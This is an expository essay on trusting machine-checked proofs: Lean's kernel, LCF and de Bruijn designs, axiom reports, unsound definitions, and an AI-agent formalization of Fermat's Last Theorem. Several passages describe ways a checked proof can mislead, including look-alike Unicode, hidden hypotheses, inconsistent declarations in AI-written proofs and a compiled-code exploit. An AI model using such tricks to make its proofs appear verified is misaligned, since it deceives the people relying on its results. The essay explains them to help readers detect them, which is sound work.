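# Trusting machine-generated formal proofs without rechecking every intermediate step

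## What does a proof checker check, and why can that be enough?

A formal proof is a mathematical argument written in an artificial language with exact rules, in enough detail for a computer program to confirm every step. Proof assistants are programs for writing and checking such proofs. The best known are Lean, Rocq (until recently Coq), Isabelle and the HOL family. For decades people wrote formal proofs themselves, and the work was slow. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, estimated about one working week for each page of an undergraduate textbook. AI systems now write formal proofs too, including long ones. A 2026 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines, which nobody will read in full.

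In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) imagines giving someone a few computer files said to contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The recipient has two questions to answer. The first is whether the files contain a derivation in the stated formal system, which a machine can check. The second is whether the formula at the end of the derivation expresses Fermat's claim. A person has to judge this property, called faithfulness, because the claim is informal. The method for answering the first question works for proofs of any length and relies on a short argument from logic and some careful programming.

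### Rules, derivations and theorems

A formal language fixes exactly which strings of symbols are statements. An axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof, and a primitive rule is an inference step that the system allows without further justification. The most familiar primitive rule is modus ponens: from A and "A implies B", conclude B. Logicians write it like this:

```
Γ ⊢ A      Γ ⊢ A → B
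---------------------
        Γ ⊢ B
```

Γ stands for a set of hypotheses, and Γ ⊢ A means that A is derivable from them. A companion rule introduces implications. If B is derivable from Γ together with A, then A → B is derivable from Γ alone. This rule lets a mathematician who began with "suppose A" drop that assumption. Barendregt and Wiedijk print a complete set of rules for predicate logic, the logic of "and", "or", "implies", "for all" and "there exists", in a version that Gerhard Gentzen devised in 1934. The sixteen rules fit on less than a page.

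A derivation is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a primitive rule. A theorem is the last line of a derivation.

No program can decide, for an arbitrary statement, whether a derivation of it exists. Checking whether a given list of lines is a derivation is far easier, since a program only has to compare each line with the rules. Barendregt and Wiedijk regard this difference as the basis of proof-checking technology, and of informal mathematics before it. The search for a proof may use intuition, luck or a large neural network, and it may fail, but the check is mechanical. A learned prover, an AI system trained to produce formal proofs, is used only in the search.

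### Three lines of Lean

Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to the Lean reference manual, he wanted to combine the trustworthiness of a small kernel with the convenience of strong automation. The kernel is the part of a proof assistant that enforces the primitive rules, and it alone determines what counts as a theorem. Most of Lean is outside the kernel and prepares material for it to check.

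The following theorem is an example from Lean's own textbook under new names:

```
theorem sandwich (r s : Prop) (hr : r) (hs : s) : r ∧ s ∧ r := by
  apply And.intro hr
  exact And.intro hs hr
```

The first line states that for any propositions r and s, given a proof hr of r and a proof hs of s, "r and s and r" holds. The other two lines are tactics. A tactic is a program that searches for or assembles a proof, which the kernel then checks. The proof starts with one goal, r ∧ s ∧ r, which Lean groups as r ∧ (s ∧ r). And.intro is the rule for "and", which takes proofs of two statements and returns a proof of both together. The second line applies it with hr as the proof of the first half, which leaves the goal s ∧ r. The third line proves that goal with hs and hr.

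Lean processes such text in stages. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree, macro expansion replaces convenient notation with more basic notation, and elaboration translates the result into a much simpler core language. The tactics run during elaboration. What they leave behind is a proof term, the complete record of the proof in a form the kernel can check. On request Lean prints it:

```
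fun r s hr hs => ⟨hr, ⟨hs, hr⟩⟩
```

Each pair of angle brackets abbreviates one use of And.intro. The textbook also gives a longer script that proves each half of the conjunction separately, and Lean builds exactly the same term from it. The proof that the kernel receives contains no record of how somebody found it.

The kernel can check this term because Lean expresses statements and proofs in one language, dependent type theory. A statement is a type, a proof of the statement is a value of that type, and checking a proof amounts to computing a type. For the term above the computation runs from the inside outwards. The variable hs has type s and hr has type r, so the inner pair has type s ∧ r. The outer pair joins hr to it and has type r ∧ (s ∧ r). The word "fun" marks a function that takes r, s, hr and hs as inputs, so the whole term has the type

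```
∀ (r s : Prop), r → s → r ∧ s ∧ r
```

The kernel now compares this type with the statement the user declared. According to the handbook *Type Checking in Lean 4*, this comparison decides whether a proof is correct. Here the two match, so the kernel adds "sandwich" to its environment, the table of accepted declarations that later proofs may cite. If a faulty tactic had produced ⟨hr, ⟨hr, hs⟩⟩ instead, the computed type would have been r ∧ r ∧ s, which doesn't match the declared statement, and the kernel would have rejected the proof.

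According to Lean's developers, the two blue ticks a user sees in the margin mean that Lean successfully elaborated the statement and that the kernel accepted a proof of it from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The ticks don't show whether those materials are sensible. Teaching notes from Brown University describe the kernel as the last resort against soundness bugs, since the elaborator must submit every new declaration to it.

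The same check applies to much larger proofs. In an example from de Moura, a general-purpose AI system translated zlib, a widely used C compression library, into Lean and then proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original at every compression level, for any input under a gigabyte. The kernel computed the type of that proof and compared it with the declared statement, as it did for the three lines above.

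### The induction behind it

If every axiom is true and every primitive rule preserves truth, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, then the last line of any derivation is true, and so every theorem is true.

The proof is by induction on a line's position in the derivation. Let the lines be A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, and suppose that all the lines before Aᵢ are true. If Aᵢ is an axiom, it is true by assumption. If it follows from earlier lines by a primitive rule, it is true because those lines are true and the rule preserves truth. The first line has nothing before it, so it must be an axiom or come from a rule that needs no premises, and in either case it is true. Every line is therefore true, including the theorem Aₙ.

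This argument holds for any n, regardless of who or what produced the derivation. If each line obeys the rules, the last line is true, even if the lines came from a random generator, a fraud or a learned prover that nobody understands.

Logicians have to prove only once for each rule that it preserves truth. We read Γ ⊢ A as "A holds in every structure in which all of Γ holds", where a structure is a set with whatever operations and relations the statements talk about. In any structure where Γ holds, the premises of modus ponens guarantee that A and A → B hold too. An implication fails only when its first part holds and its second does not, so B must also hold. For the rule that introduces implications, there are two cases in a structure where Γ holds. If A fails, A → B holds. If A holds, the premise gives B, so A → B holds. Fourteen more checks of this kind complete the proof for predicate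 logic, and the result applies to every derivation in it.

This is why people who care about trust prefer logics with few rules. Pollack counted 108 rules in a published description of Nuprl, another proof assistant, along with several pages of informal side conditions, and he found that system less satisfactory for this reason. The induction has the same structure for Lean's type theory, which is richer than predicate logic, but "true" then has to mean true in a mathematical model of the type theory, and building such a model takes a lot of work.

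Someone who doubts an axiom can still use the result. Brouwer rejected the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false. A follower of his will not accept a theorem that needs this law, but can still accept that the theorem follows from it. Pollack uses only this weaker reading, and writes about derivability rather than truth.

On paper the argument needs only true axioms and truth-preserving rules. A computer adds conditions of its own.

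Every theorem must be derived through the rules, because the induction doesn't cover statements added to the table of accepted statements in any other way. Lean has a debugging option that skips the kernel, and the developers' manual cites using it in a proof as a clear example of dishonesty.

The kernel must also implement the rules correctly. The induction covers modus ponens as logicians define it. If the kernel's matching code has a bug, the kernel enforces a different rule, to which the induction does not apply.

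Finally, the statement the kernel checked must be the statement the user reads. The kernel checks a tree of symbols in memory, and a parser and a printing program translate between that tree and the text on the user's screen. Pollack complained that discussions of trustworthy kernels often overlook this translation. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes how someone could exploit it, for instance by using look-alike Unicode characters to hide a change to a key definition.

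### A kernel in a dozen lines

The conditions are easier to see in the following toy kernel, which is short enough to read in full. Its logic has one connective (implication), two families of axioms and one primitive rule. The notation A → B stands for Imp(A, B).

```
module Kernel
  exports Formula, Thm, axK, axS, mp, statement    -- but not Proved

  type Formula = Atom(name) | Imp(Formula, Formula)
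  type Thm     = Proved(Formula)

  axK(A, B)    = Proved( A → (B → A) )
  axS(A, B, C) = Proved( (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)) )

  mp(Proved(F), Proved(A)) =
      if F has the form A → B, with this same A
      then Proved(B)
      else fail

  statement(Proved(A)) = A
```

A value of type Thm is a formula wrapped in Proved, which marks the formula as a theorem. Code outside the module can pass these values around and read the formulas inside, but it cannot apply Proved itself because the module does not export it. New theorems can therefore come only from axK, axS and mp.

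Outside code can still do useful work. This function proves A → A for any formula A, with five calls to the kernel:

```
identity(A) =
  s1 = axS(A, A → A, A)   -- (A → ((A → A) → A)) → ((A → (A → A)) → (A → A))
  s2 = axK(A, A → A)      -- A → ((A → A) → A)
  s3 = mp(s1, s2)         -- (A → (A → A)) → (A → A)
  s4 = axK(A, A)          -- A → (A → A)
  return mp(s3, s4)       -- A → A
```

Nobody has to trust the function `identity`. If its author had confused two of the formulas, either `mp` would have failed or the function would have returned a different theorem, which a reader could see from the theorem's statement.

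Suppose the outside code is hostile, or a learned prover wrote it and nobody has looked at it. A forgery would be a value of type Thm that contains a bare atom Q, which should not be provable because it is false under some assignment of truth values. The compiler rejects any outside code that writes Proved(Q), because the name Proved is not visible outside the module. A call to mp with theorems that do not fit together fails and returns nothing, and a program that crashes or loops forever also returns nothing. Every value of type Thm was produced by axK, axS or mp.

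The induction from the previous section applies here, with kernel calls in place of lines. The formulas from axK and axS are true under every assignment of truth values. (For axK, the formula A → (B → A) could be false only if A were true and B → A false, but B → A is false only if A is false.) When mp is given two formulas that are true under every assignment, the formula it returns is too. So every theorem in memory is true under every assignment. Q is not, so no sequence of calls can produce it, however large or clever the outside program is.

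All of this depends on the programming language protecting the type. Many languages provide ways around that protection, such as an instruction that reinterprets arbitrary data as a value of any type, or direct access to memory. Mutable data can also defeat it, though less obviously. If outside code could edit the formula that "statement" returns, it could prove A → A legitimately and then overwrite the formula inside the theorem with Q.

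Removing a single comparison from the toy kernel would make every formula in the language a theorem. Without the words "with this same A", mp no longer compares the two formulas. For any theorem T and any formula Q, the call axK(Q, T) gives Q → (T → Q). The faulty mp, applied to that and to T, returns T → Q although nobody has proved Q. Applying mp to T → Q and T, which is a legitimate step, then returns Q.

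### Milner's design and de Bruijn's

Robin Milner developed the protected theorem type because an earlier proof checker ran out of memory. *From LCF to HOL*, a history by Gordon, a member of the later project, describes this checker, LCF ("Logic for Computable Functions"), which Milner and a few colleagues built at Stanford in 1972. LCF built a data structure for every proof, and large proofs used up the machine's memory. Users also had no easy way to add to its fixed set of proof commands.

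Milner moved to Edinburgh around 1973 and addressed both problems in a successor system. To save memory, the new system carried out each proof step and kept only the result. Gordon compares this to a lecturer at a small blackboard who erases earlier parts of a proof to make room for later ones. The system then needed another way to guarantee that a stored result came from a proof. Milner made "theorem" an abstract data type, with the axioms as its predefined values and the inference rules as its only operations, and he relied on strict type checking to prevent any other code from creating a theorem. The toy kernel above uses the same design on a smaller scale.

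The second problem, the fixed commands, led to a new programming language, ML, in which users could write their own proof procedures, which Milner called tactics. ML treats functions as ordinary values so that tactics can take other tactics as inputs, and it has exceptions because tactics often fail. Users could now program freely without making the logic unsound. Paulson's slides *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle* (2012) reproduce the promise, from the preface of the 1979 book on Edinburgh LCF, that whatever procedures users define, "all values of type thm must be theorems".

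Later work moved more code out of the trusted part. Edinburgh LCF's simplifier, a large program that rewrites formulas, was built in as a primitive. Paulson rebuilt it in the early 1980s as ordinary code that calls the basic rules, so an error in it could waste time but no longer create a false theorem. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel point out in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* that Isabelle/HOL still rests on Milner's foundation.

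LCF does not keep a record of the proof steps. After the session, a user has the theorem and the script that produced it, so a sceptic who wants to see the steps must run the script again in the same system, with all its tactics.

A few years earlier, N. G. de Bruijn had taken the opposite approach with Automath, a language he designed in Eindhoven in the late 1960s for writing complete mathematical proofs into a computer. Eindhoven University of Technology's *About Automath* recounts that the project tested the language on a whole textbook, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, and finished despite weak computers and almost no text-editing software. Automath had no proof automation, so the user wrote every detail. The system stored the proof, and the checker only had to confirm that each step obeyed a small number of rules.

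Other people can check a stored proof with a different program, including one they write themselves if they distrust the existing checker. Barendregt and Wiedijk say that a proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if a small program can independently check its proofs. They argue that even if a proof takes up megabytes, the program that verifies it is still short enough for a mathematician to inspect in the usual way.

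Pollack bases his account of belief on this. A reader who cannot follow the proof can follow the checker, and so comes to believe the theorem indirectly, by understanding the mechanism that accepted it. The checker he has in mind uses no search or heuristics. He also would not accept a digital certificate that some tool had approved the theorem, because he thinks a checker may accept a theorem only after checking a proof of it.

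Lean mostly follows de Bruijn's design. It keeps proof terms and can export them to a file, which an external checker (a separately written kernel) can recheck without using any part of Lean. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents one such checker, written in Lean itself. It can verify all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and runs between 20% and 50% slower than the original C++ kernel. Lean's developers also list nanoda and nanobruijn, both written in Rust, and point out that a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would reveal alone.

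Some kernels are much smaller than others. HOL Light, a proof assistant in Milner's tradition, has a kernel of fewer than 500 lines, according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*. When Dvořák (2025) asked other Lean users for the corresponding number in *Trusted codebase size*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn guessed about 20,000 lines for Lean's kernel and 6,000 to 8,000 for the external checkers. He warned that some of this might be wrong and that the kernel's boundary is not sharp. A patient specialist can read 500 lines in a day or two, but very few people will ever read 20,000.

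A checker saves reading only if it is shorter than the proofs it checks. Pollack reports a remark by J Moore, one of the creators of the theorem prover NQTHM, that for years the program was longer than all the proofs it had checked put together, so anyone who wanted to believe them all would have done better to read them. That changed only when Natarajan Shankar used NQTHM to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Even a 20,000-line kernel saves a lot of reading when it checks 13 million lines of proof.

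### What people stop doing

In both designs, a machine checks every step. An LCF-style system checks each step as it performs it, and a de Bruijn-style system can check them all again on request. People no longer have to reread the steps. The machine matches patterns and substitutes terms, which is the part of refereeing that people find tedious and do badly. Paulson (2023) observes in *When is a computer proof a proof?* that a machine is usually much harder to convince than a knowledgeable mathematician, and that formal proofs suffer from too much detail where informal ones have gaps.

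Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected in 1979 that mathematicians come to trust a theorem gradually, by discussing, teaching and using it, whereas a machine-checked proof can only be accepted or rejected as a whole. Pollack accepts their account of how trust grows but argues that it doesn't exclude machines. People can examine checkers, write rival ones and compare results, and confidence then grows much as it does for an ordinary theorem. I find Pollack's argument more convincing, though it assumes that people actually read the checkers. He also concedes that believing a machine-checked proof requires knowledge about the physical world, because the hardware must behave as physics predicts, and that following a proof in one's own head does not seem to require this.

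### Many small risks against a few shared ones

Informal proofs have also contained errors. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and years passed before anyone found the mistake in it. Andrew Wiles discovered an error in his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and twelve specialists refereed the repaired version. The classification of finite simple groups filled about 10,000 pages and relied on "well-known" results, some of which turned out to be invalid.

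A simple calculation shows why length is so dangerous to a chain of human judgements. Suppose that each step is right with probability 99.99%, independently of the others, and that the chain has 29,511 steps. The probability that all of them are right is

0.9999^29,511 ≈ 0.052,

or about 5%. The expected number of wrong steps is about three. To make the whole chain right with probability 99%, the author could afford only one error in roughly 2.9 million steps, which is far beyond what careful people achieve.

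If each step has the same fixed chance of being wrong, the probability that a whole proof is flawless approaches zero as the proof gets longer. The 5% figure illustrates this effect, but it doesn't estimate how many theorems with long proofs are true, because mistakes cluster in the difficult passages, where referees look hardest, and a wrong step is often easy to repair.

For a kernel-checked proof the sum looks different. An accepted theorem can fail to be a real one only if something in the trusted base is wrong. The trusted base consists of the logic and its axioms, the kernel, and the software and hardware under it. The probability of a false acceptance is therefore at most

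P(unsound logic or axioms) + P(kernel fault that lets this proof through) + P(fault in the platform).

None of these terms has the number of steps as an exponent, so their total does not automatically grow with the length of the proof. If each term were, for illustration, one in a thousand, the total would be at most 0.3%.

A longer proof is still slightly riskier, because it exercises more of the kernel's code and keeps the hardware running longer. Pollack doubted that anyone could usefully calculate the probability of software errors in large computations, and there is no good way to estimate these risks numerically. But the comparison with an informal chain of reasoning depends only on how the risks grow with proof length.

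Sharing a kernel also means sharing its faults. A fault in a kernel casts doubt on every theorem the kernel has accepted, whereas a referee's oversight damages only one paper. Real kernels have had such faults, including one recorded in the July release notes of Lean (2026), and finding one is no longer a matter of chance once an author, human or AI, looks for it. But work on the kernel benefits the whole library. After a repair, the machine can recheck all 270,000 theorems, so nobody has to send them back to referees.

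## What do added lemmas and definitions do to a conclusion?

Authors divide a proof of 13 million lines into lemmas, which are intermediate statements they prove and later cite by name, instead of writing it as one list of primitive steps. They also introduce definitions to keep statements short, leave gaps they mean to fill, and occasionally add axioms. The kernel records all four in its table of accepted declarations, and later proofs can cite any of them in the same way. The final theorem may hold outright, hold on a condition, or be worthless, depending on which of them its proof used.

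### Citing a lemma

Logicians describe the use of a lemma with a rule that Gentzen called cut:

```
Γ ⊢ A      Γ, A ⊢ B
---------------------
        Γ ⊢ B
```

The left premise is that the lemma A can be derived from the hypotheses Γ, and the right premise is that B can be derived from Γ with A as an extra hypothesis. By the rule, B can then be derived from Γ alone.

Cut adds no theorems, because the two rules for implication can replace each use of it. Implication introduction turns Γ, A ⊢ B into Γ ⊢ A → B, and modus ponens combines this with Γ ⊢ A to give Γ ⊢ B. An author could also remove the lemma by replacing each use of the hypothesis A in the derivation of B with the full derivation of A. The resulting proof is longer but has the same conclusion, B.

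Gentzen proved a stronger theorem about another of his calculi, in which cut is a primitive rule and simple pasting isn't enough to remove it. He showed how to turn any derivation in that calculus into one without cuts. Logicians call such a rule admissible because every theorem can still be proved without it, even though no fixed sequence of the other rules can replace it.

In Lean, a proof cites a lemma by name. If a later proof uses the theorem "sandwich" from the example above, the kernel looks up the stored statement, checks that the proofs supplied for its hypotheses have the right types, and accepts the conclusion. It doesn't recheck the old proof.

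### Thirty lemmas and a billion steps

The saving can be enormous. Suppose a starting fact L₀ says that for every number n, if n has some property P, then n + 1 has it too. Lemma L₁ says that if n has P, then n + 2 has it, and its proof uses L₀ twice. Lemma L₂ reaches n + 4 by using L₁ twice. In general

Lₖ: for every n, P(n) → P(n + 2ᵏ),

and the proof of Lₖ cites Lₖ₋₁ once at n and once at n + 2ᵏ⁻¹. Thirty such lemmas contain 60 citations between them.

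If we replace each citation with the proof it cites, each level doubles the number of uses of L₀, so the expanded proof of L₃₀ uses L₀ 2³⁰ times, or 1,073,741,824. A kernel that checked a million uses per second would need about 18 minutes. With sixty lemmas, it would need roughly 36,500 years, while the unexpanded proof would still fit on a few pages.

In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found families of statements in predicate logic that have short proofs with lemmas, but whose shortest proofs without lemmas grow like a tower of exponents, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on, with the tower getting higher from one statement to the next. This growth comes from applying lemmas to other lemmas. For example, a lemma that turns any step into a double step gives 4 steps when applied to itself. A row of three copies gives 16, a row of four gives 65,536, and a row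 of five gives 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits.

So the expanded proof of a large theorem exists only mathematically, and no computer could store it. Soundness doesn't require producing it, because the earlier induction also works when a line of the proof cites a statement that has already been derived.

### Four kinds of entry

These four lines of Lean each add something that later proofs may use:

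```
theorem add_nothing (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl     -- a proved lemma
theorem gap (n : Nat) : n ≤ n * n := by sorry        -- a placeholder
def triple (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n + n              -- a definition
axiom wish : ∀ n : Nat, n < 100                      -- an axiom
```

The lemma "add_nothing" has a complete proof ("rfl" tells Lean that both sides compute to the same value), so citing it costs nothing.

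In Lean, "sorry" is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean prints a warning but accepts the statement and lets later proofs cite it. If the proof of a theorem T relies on an unproved statement A, it establishes only A → T. If somebody later proves A, the cut rule removes the condition, and the proof of T doesn't have to change.

Mathematicians sometimes set out to prove a conditional theorem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a five-year project to formalize a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he promised his funder only to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s. That reduction would be substantial work, and a reader who trusts the older literature could then accept the theorem.

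In the simplest case, a definition introduces a name as an abbreviation, so a reader can replace "triple n" with "n + n + n" everywhere. Logicians call such an addition to a theory a conservative extension because it makes no new statements in the old vocabulary provable. If a theorem doesn't mention "triple" but its proof does, the theorem can also be proved without the definition.

An axiom, like a placeholder, makes every theorem that uses it conditional on it, but the condition is permanent because no proof of the axiom is expected. Rute (2025), advising people who want others to look at their AI-written proofs, allowed that an axiom might reasonably stand for an important earlier result that is too hard to verify in Lean. He added that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. The factor of two is a rule of thumb, but each axiom does make a proof harder to trust, because a reader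 has to judge it separately and consider whether all the axioms are consistent together.

### One false assumption

The axiom "wish" above is false, and the damage doesn't stop at numbers over 100. With its help Lean accepts this:

```
theorem nonsense (a b c n : Nat) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n :=
  absurd (wish 100) (Nat.lt_irrefl 100)
```

The term "wish 100" proves that 100 is less than 100, and the library lemma Nat.lt_irrefl proves the negation. The function "absurd" takes proofs of a statement and its negation and returns a proof of any statement. The theorem looks like a stronger form of Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because 1¹ + 1¹ = 2¹.

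The kernel has correctly verified that if every number is below 100, then no powers add up in this way. "Not A" means that A implies a contradiction, so applying modus ponens to A and "not A" gives the contradiction, and in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Readers therefore learn nothing about powers from this conditional.

Lean's command "#print axioms" produces an axiom report, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through its lemmas. The report for the theorem "nonsense" includes the axiom "wish", and would still include it if there were a thousand intermediate lemmas between them. A "sorry" anywhere in the proof or its lemmas also appears in the list, under the name sorryAx.

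An ordinary mathematical theorem in Lean typically depends on up to three standard axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in the quotient of a type by a relation, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type known to have one. If a theorem depends on any other axiom, that axiom needs an explanation.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in September 2026, is a good example. It presents a few lines of code to which Lean gave its usual blue ticks. The code used a fault in a function that extracts part of a string. When the part started at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gave the empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole string. By evaluating the same expression both ways, the code derived that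 an empty string equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed in the same way as "nonsense" did. The axiom report listed the three standard axioms and a fourth, which Lean had added because the proof relied on the result of compiled code. Anyone who printed the report could see that the proof relied on more than the kernel.

An axiom report omits a theorem's hypotheses. If an author writes "wish" as a hypothesis instead of an axiom, it becomes part of the theorem's statement and the report doesn't list it. Lean also lets an author declare variables and hypotheses at the top of a file, some distance from the theorem that uses them, and Rute mentions inconsistent declarations there as a simple way for an AI-written proof to look better than it is. A reader therefore needs both the axiom report and the full statement as the kernel stores it.

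### When definitions are more than abbreviations

Definitions are harmless only if they are conservative, and a proof assistant has to enforce that. For example, if a system allowed someone to define c circularly as "not c", then c would be true exactly when it was false.

For some years Isabelle/HOL allowed a less obvious circle. Its users may declare a constant first and define it later, and they may introduce a new type by specifying the set of values it should contain. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu, in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (2015), combined the two features. In simplified notation:

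```
declare  c : bool                   -- c is true or false, definition to follow
type     T = { True, c }
define   c = not (all elements of T are equal)
```

If c is true, the set { True, c } has one element, so all elements of T are equal, and c is false by its definition. If c is false, the set has two elements, so they aren't all equal, and c is true. Both cases are contradictory, so Isabelle could prove anything.

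The fault was in Isabelle's check for circular definitions, not in a primitive rule. The check followed dependencies from one constant to another and missed a circle that passed through a type. Kunčar and Popescu devised a stricter condition that tracks constants and types together, and proved that definitions satisfying it cannot introduce a contradiction. Isabelle's developers adopted the stricter check.

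Freedom from contradiction is a weaker property than conservativity. Adding the continuum hypothesis to set theory, for instance, creates no contradiction if there wasn't one already, but it settles a question in the old vocabulary that the theory had left open. In 2018 the same two researchers showed in *Safety and Conservativity of Definitions in HOL and Isabelle/HOL* that the definitions Isabelle now accepts are also conservative, meaning that they make no new statements in the old vocabulary provable.

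An axiom report would not have revealed the circularity through T. It lists only axioms, and readers assume that everything else in the development is either proved or a harmless abbreviation. The trusted base therefore includes the rules for accepting definitions as well as the rules of inference.

### Pieces that people check separately

So far, one kernel has checked the whole development in order. A large project may instead check its theorems one at a time, possibly on different machines. Each check uses only the statements of the theorems that the parent theorem cites, called its children, and shows that the parent holds if its children do. Together, the checks prove the top theorem only under certain conditions.

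When a proof relies on a lemma, the statement it assumes must be the same one that was proved. If the proof uses the lemma for all n, proving the lemma only for n > 2 is not enough.

The words in the two statements also have to mean the same thing, which identical text doesn't guarantee, so both checks need the same definitions and library versions. During the Fermat run described below, an AI agent's file failed to compile because mathlib uses the name Gamma for two unrelated objects, a function on the complex numbers and a family of matrix groups. The meaning of the bare name depends on which parts of the library the file has opened.

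Each proof may use only the permitted axioms and its declared children. Otherwise, one extra assumption in any of thousands of files would make every result that depends on it untrustworthy. A checker that examines only one file can miss such an assumption in the files it imports. For example, a script on Reservoir, the Lean package index, rechecks every declaration in a file with the kernel but doesn't check the file's imports unless the user modifies the script.

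Finally, no theorem may depend on itself through a chain of citations. Take two lemmas, A and B, that two people check separately:

```
-- file 1: B is a stub, A is the theorem under test
theorem B : 2 = 1 := by sorry
theorem A : 1 = 2 := B.symm

-- file 2: A is a stub, B is the theorem under test
theorem A : 1 = 2 := by sorry
theorem B : 2 = 1 := A.symm
```

The suffix ".symm" swaps the two sides of an equation. In file 1, A follows from B, and in file 2, B follows from A. Each file gives a correct proof from its declared child, the statements match exactly, and both files use the same definitions and no axiom beyond the stub. Together, the two checks establish only that A and B are equivalent. Anyone who marked A as proved because B had a checked proof, and B as proved because A had one, would have recorded two false theorems.

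Two lemmas in a single Lean environment cannot each depend on the other, because a proof can cite only what the environment already contains, so the first lemma added could not cite the second.

If a finite collection of theorems has no circular citations, checking each theorem separately is enough to establish them all. At least one theorem must cite no others, so its check establishes it unconditionally. The cut rule then removes it as a condition from every theorem that cites it. Another theorem now has no conditions left, and the argument repeats until it reaches the main theorem. This is the induction from the first section, applied to whole theorems instead of lines.

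### Prove2Me

An AI system used this kind of bookkeeping to write the 2026 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on Prove2Me, a platform developed mainly at Columbia University (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Prove2Me*). The platform stores each theorem as a "card" with a description in ordinary language, a list of imports and a formal statement that ends in "sorry". Nobody can edit a statement after publication. A proof is a separate file containing a theorem named "solution", and the platform compiles it in the same environment as the card, pinned to one version of Lean and mathlib. It accepts the file if the type of "solution" matches the card's statement exactly and the file contains no "sorry" and adds no axioms.

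A proof may import other cards, including ones nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call such a conditional proof a proof-sketch. Their running example is Hao Huang's 2019 theorem on subgraphs of the hypercube, which settled the Sensitivity Conjecture in computer science. The sketch derives the theorem from four smaller statements, including a classical result on matrix eigenvalues. Each statement becomes a problem an agent can work on without downloading or compiling the main theorem. When all four have proofs, the platform marks the main theorem as proved.

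This saves a lot of computation. In an ordinary Lean project, changing one file makes Lean recompile every file that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed and the statement is the same.

A sketch can be valid and still not establish its conclusion if it relies on a false statement. In the Sensitivity Conjecture project, one agent submitted a sketch that imported a statement called "gotsman_linial". The statement lacked a condition for a boundary case, and a second agent proved its negation. The sketch was still a correct derivation, but from a false assumption. The first agent then added the missing condition in a new statement, which completed the branch.

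Chen and colleagues state as a formal property that a theorem is verified if all its imported children are, but they don't discuss circular imports. If the platform marks a theorem as proved only after all its children are marked, neither A nor B in the example above is ever marked, which is the safe outcome. However, a statement may have several proofs. Suppose A has a proof that doesn't depend on B, B is proved from A, and somebody later adds a second proof of A that cites B. Both theorems are correctly marked as proved, but anyone who exports the second proof of A with the proof of B exports a circular argument. Somebody therefore has to check the citations in the particular proofs that a project releases.

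### Eleven days in August

The AI company Anthropic began its successful Fermat run in the early hours of 7 August 2026 with a team of agents based on its model Claude. In earlier attempts, according to Anthropic, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia group behind Prove2Me, adds that the agents duplicated each other's work. These failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting boilerplate. The successful run used Prove2Me's graph of open and proved statements as a shared memory.

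*Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* is Anthropic's main account of the project. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities. The agents wrote the other statements and all the proofs, building on mathlib and adapting 106 files from two earlier projects.

The mathematics follows the proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor, in the version that Taylor published with Henri Darmon and Fred Diamond in 1995. A counterexample to Fermat's claim would produce a particular elliptic curve, named after Gerhard Frey. A theorem of Barry Mazur shows that a certain algebraic object attached to the curve cannot break into smaller parts. Wiles's argument shows that the curve is modular, meaning it corresponds to a highly symmetric function called a modular form. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then leads to a modular form of a kind that doesn't exist. Buzzard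 notes in his Xena post that the new argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, and that an earlier formalization by other people covers the smaller ones. The project used that earlier result as an ordinary proved lemma.

The final tree has 29,511 theorems, each on its own card, and about 533,000 supporting lemmas inside the proof files. Each card averages about 18 supporting lemmas and 440 lines of code. The platform had recorded around 30,300 proved theorems by the end, some of which the final proof doesn't use.

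For most of the eleven days, the upper part of the tree depended on statements that were still open. The agents proved the central step of Ribet's argument on day 8, for example, but the rest of his theorem remained conditional. At 10 p.m. on 17 August, an agent proved the last open statement. Within seconds the platform marked its parent as proved, then the parent's parent, and so on through Ribet's theorem and the last part of Wiles's argument to Fermat's Last Theorem.

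### False lemmas and repeated ones

The agents also proposed lemmas that were false. Before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, and this caught several errors early. The first check sometimes missed an error. On day 11, one agent reported that a lemma it had passed as a reviewer was false. Another agent had found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had reasoned about but not computed.

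In a similar case that evening, about an hour and a half before the end, an agent objected to a lemma that a reviewing agent had approved. The reviewing agent had reasoned that if r·F = r·G for two maps F and G into a curve with an addition law, then F = G. But such a curve has nonzero points that give zero when multiplied by r, so F and G can differ by one of these points and still satisfy r·F = r·G. Similarly, on a clock face, doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2. The reviewing agent rechecked its argument, found the mistake and decided to post a correction.

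These reviews saved time, but the soundness of the final theorem didn't depend on them. If both reviewers had passed a false lemma, the agents could have written correct sketches that used it, but no agent could have proved it, assuming that the kernel and the axioms are sound. The branch would have stayed open, and every result that depended on it would have stayed conditional. In an informal proof, a false lemma that the referees miss becomes part of the argument.

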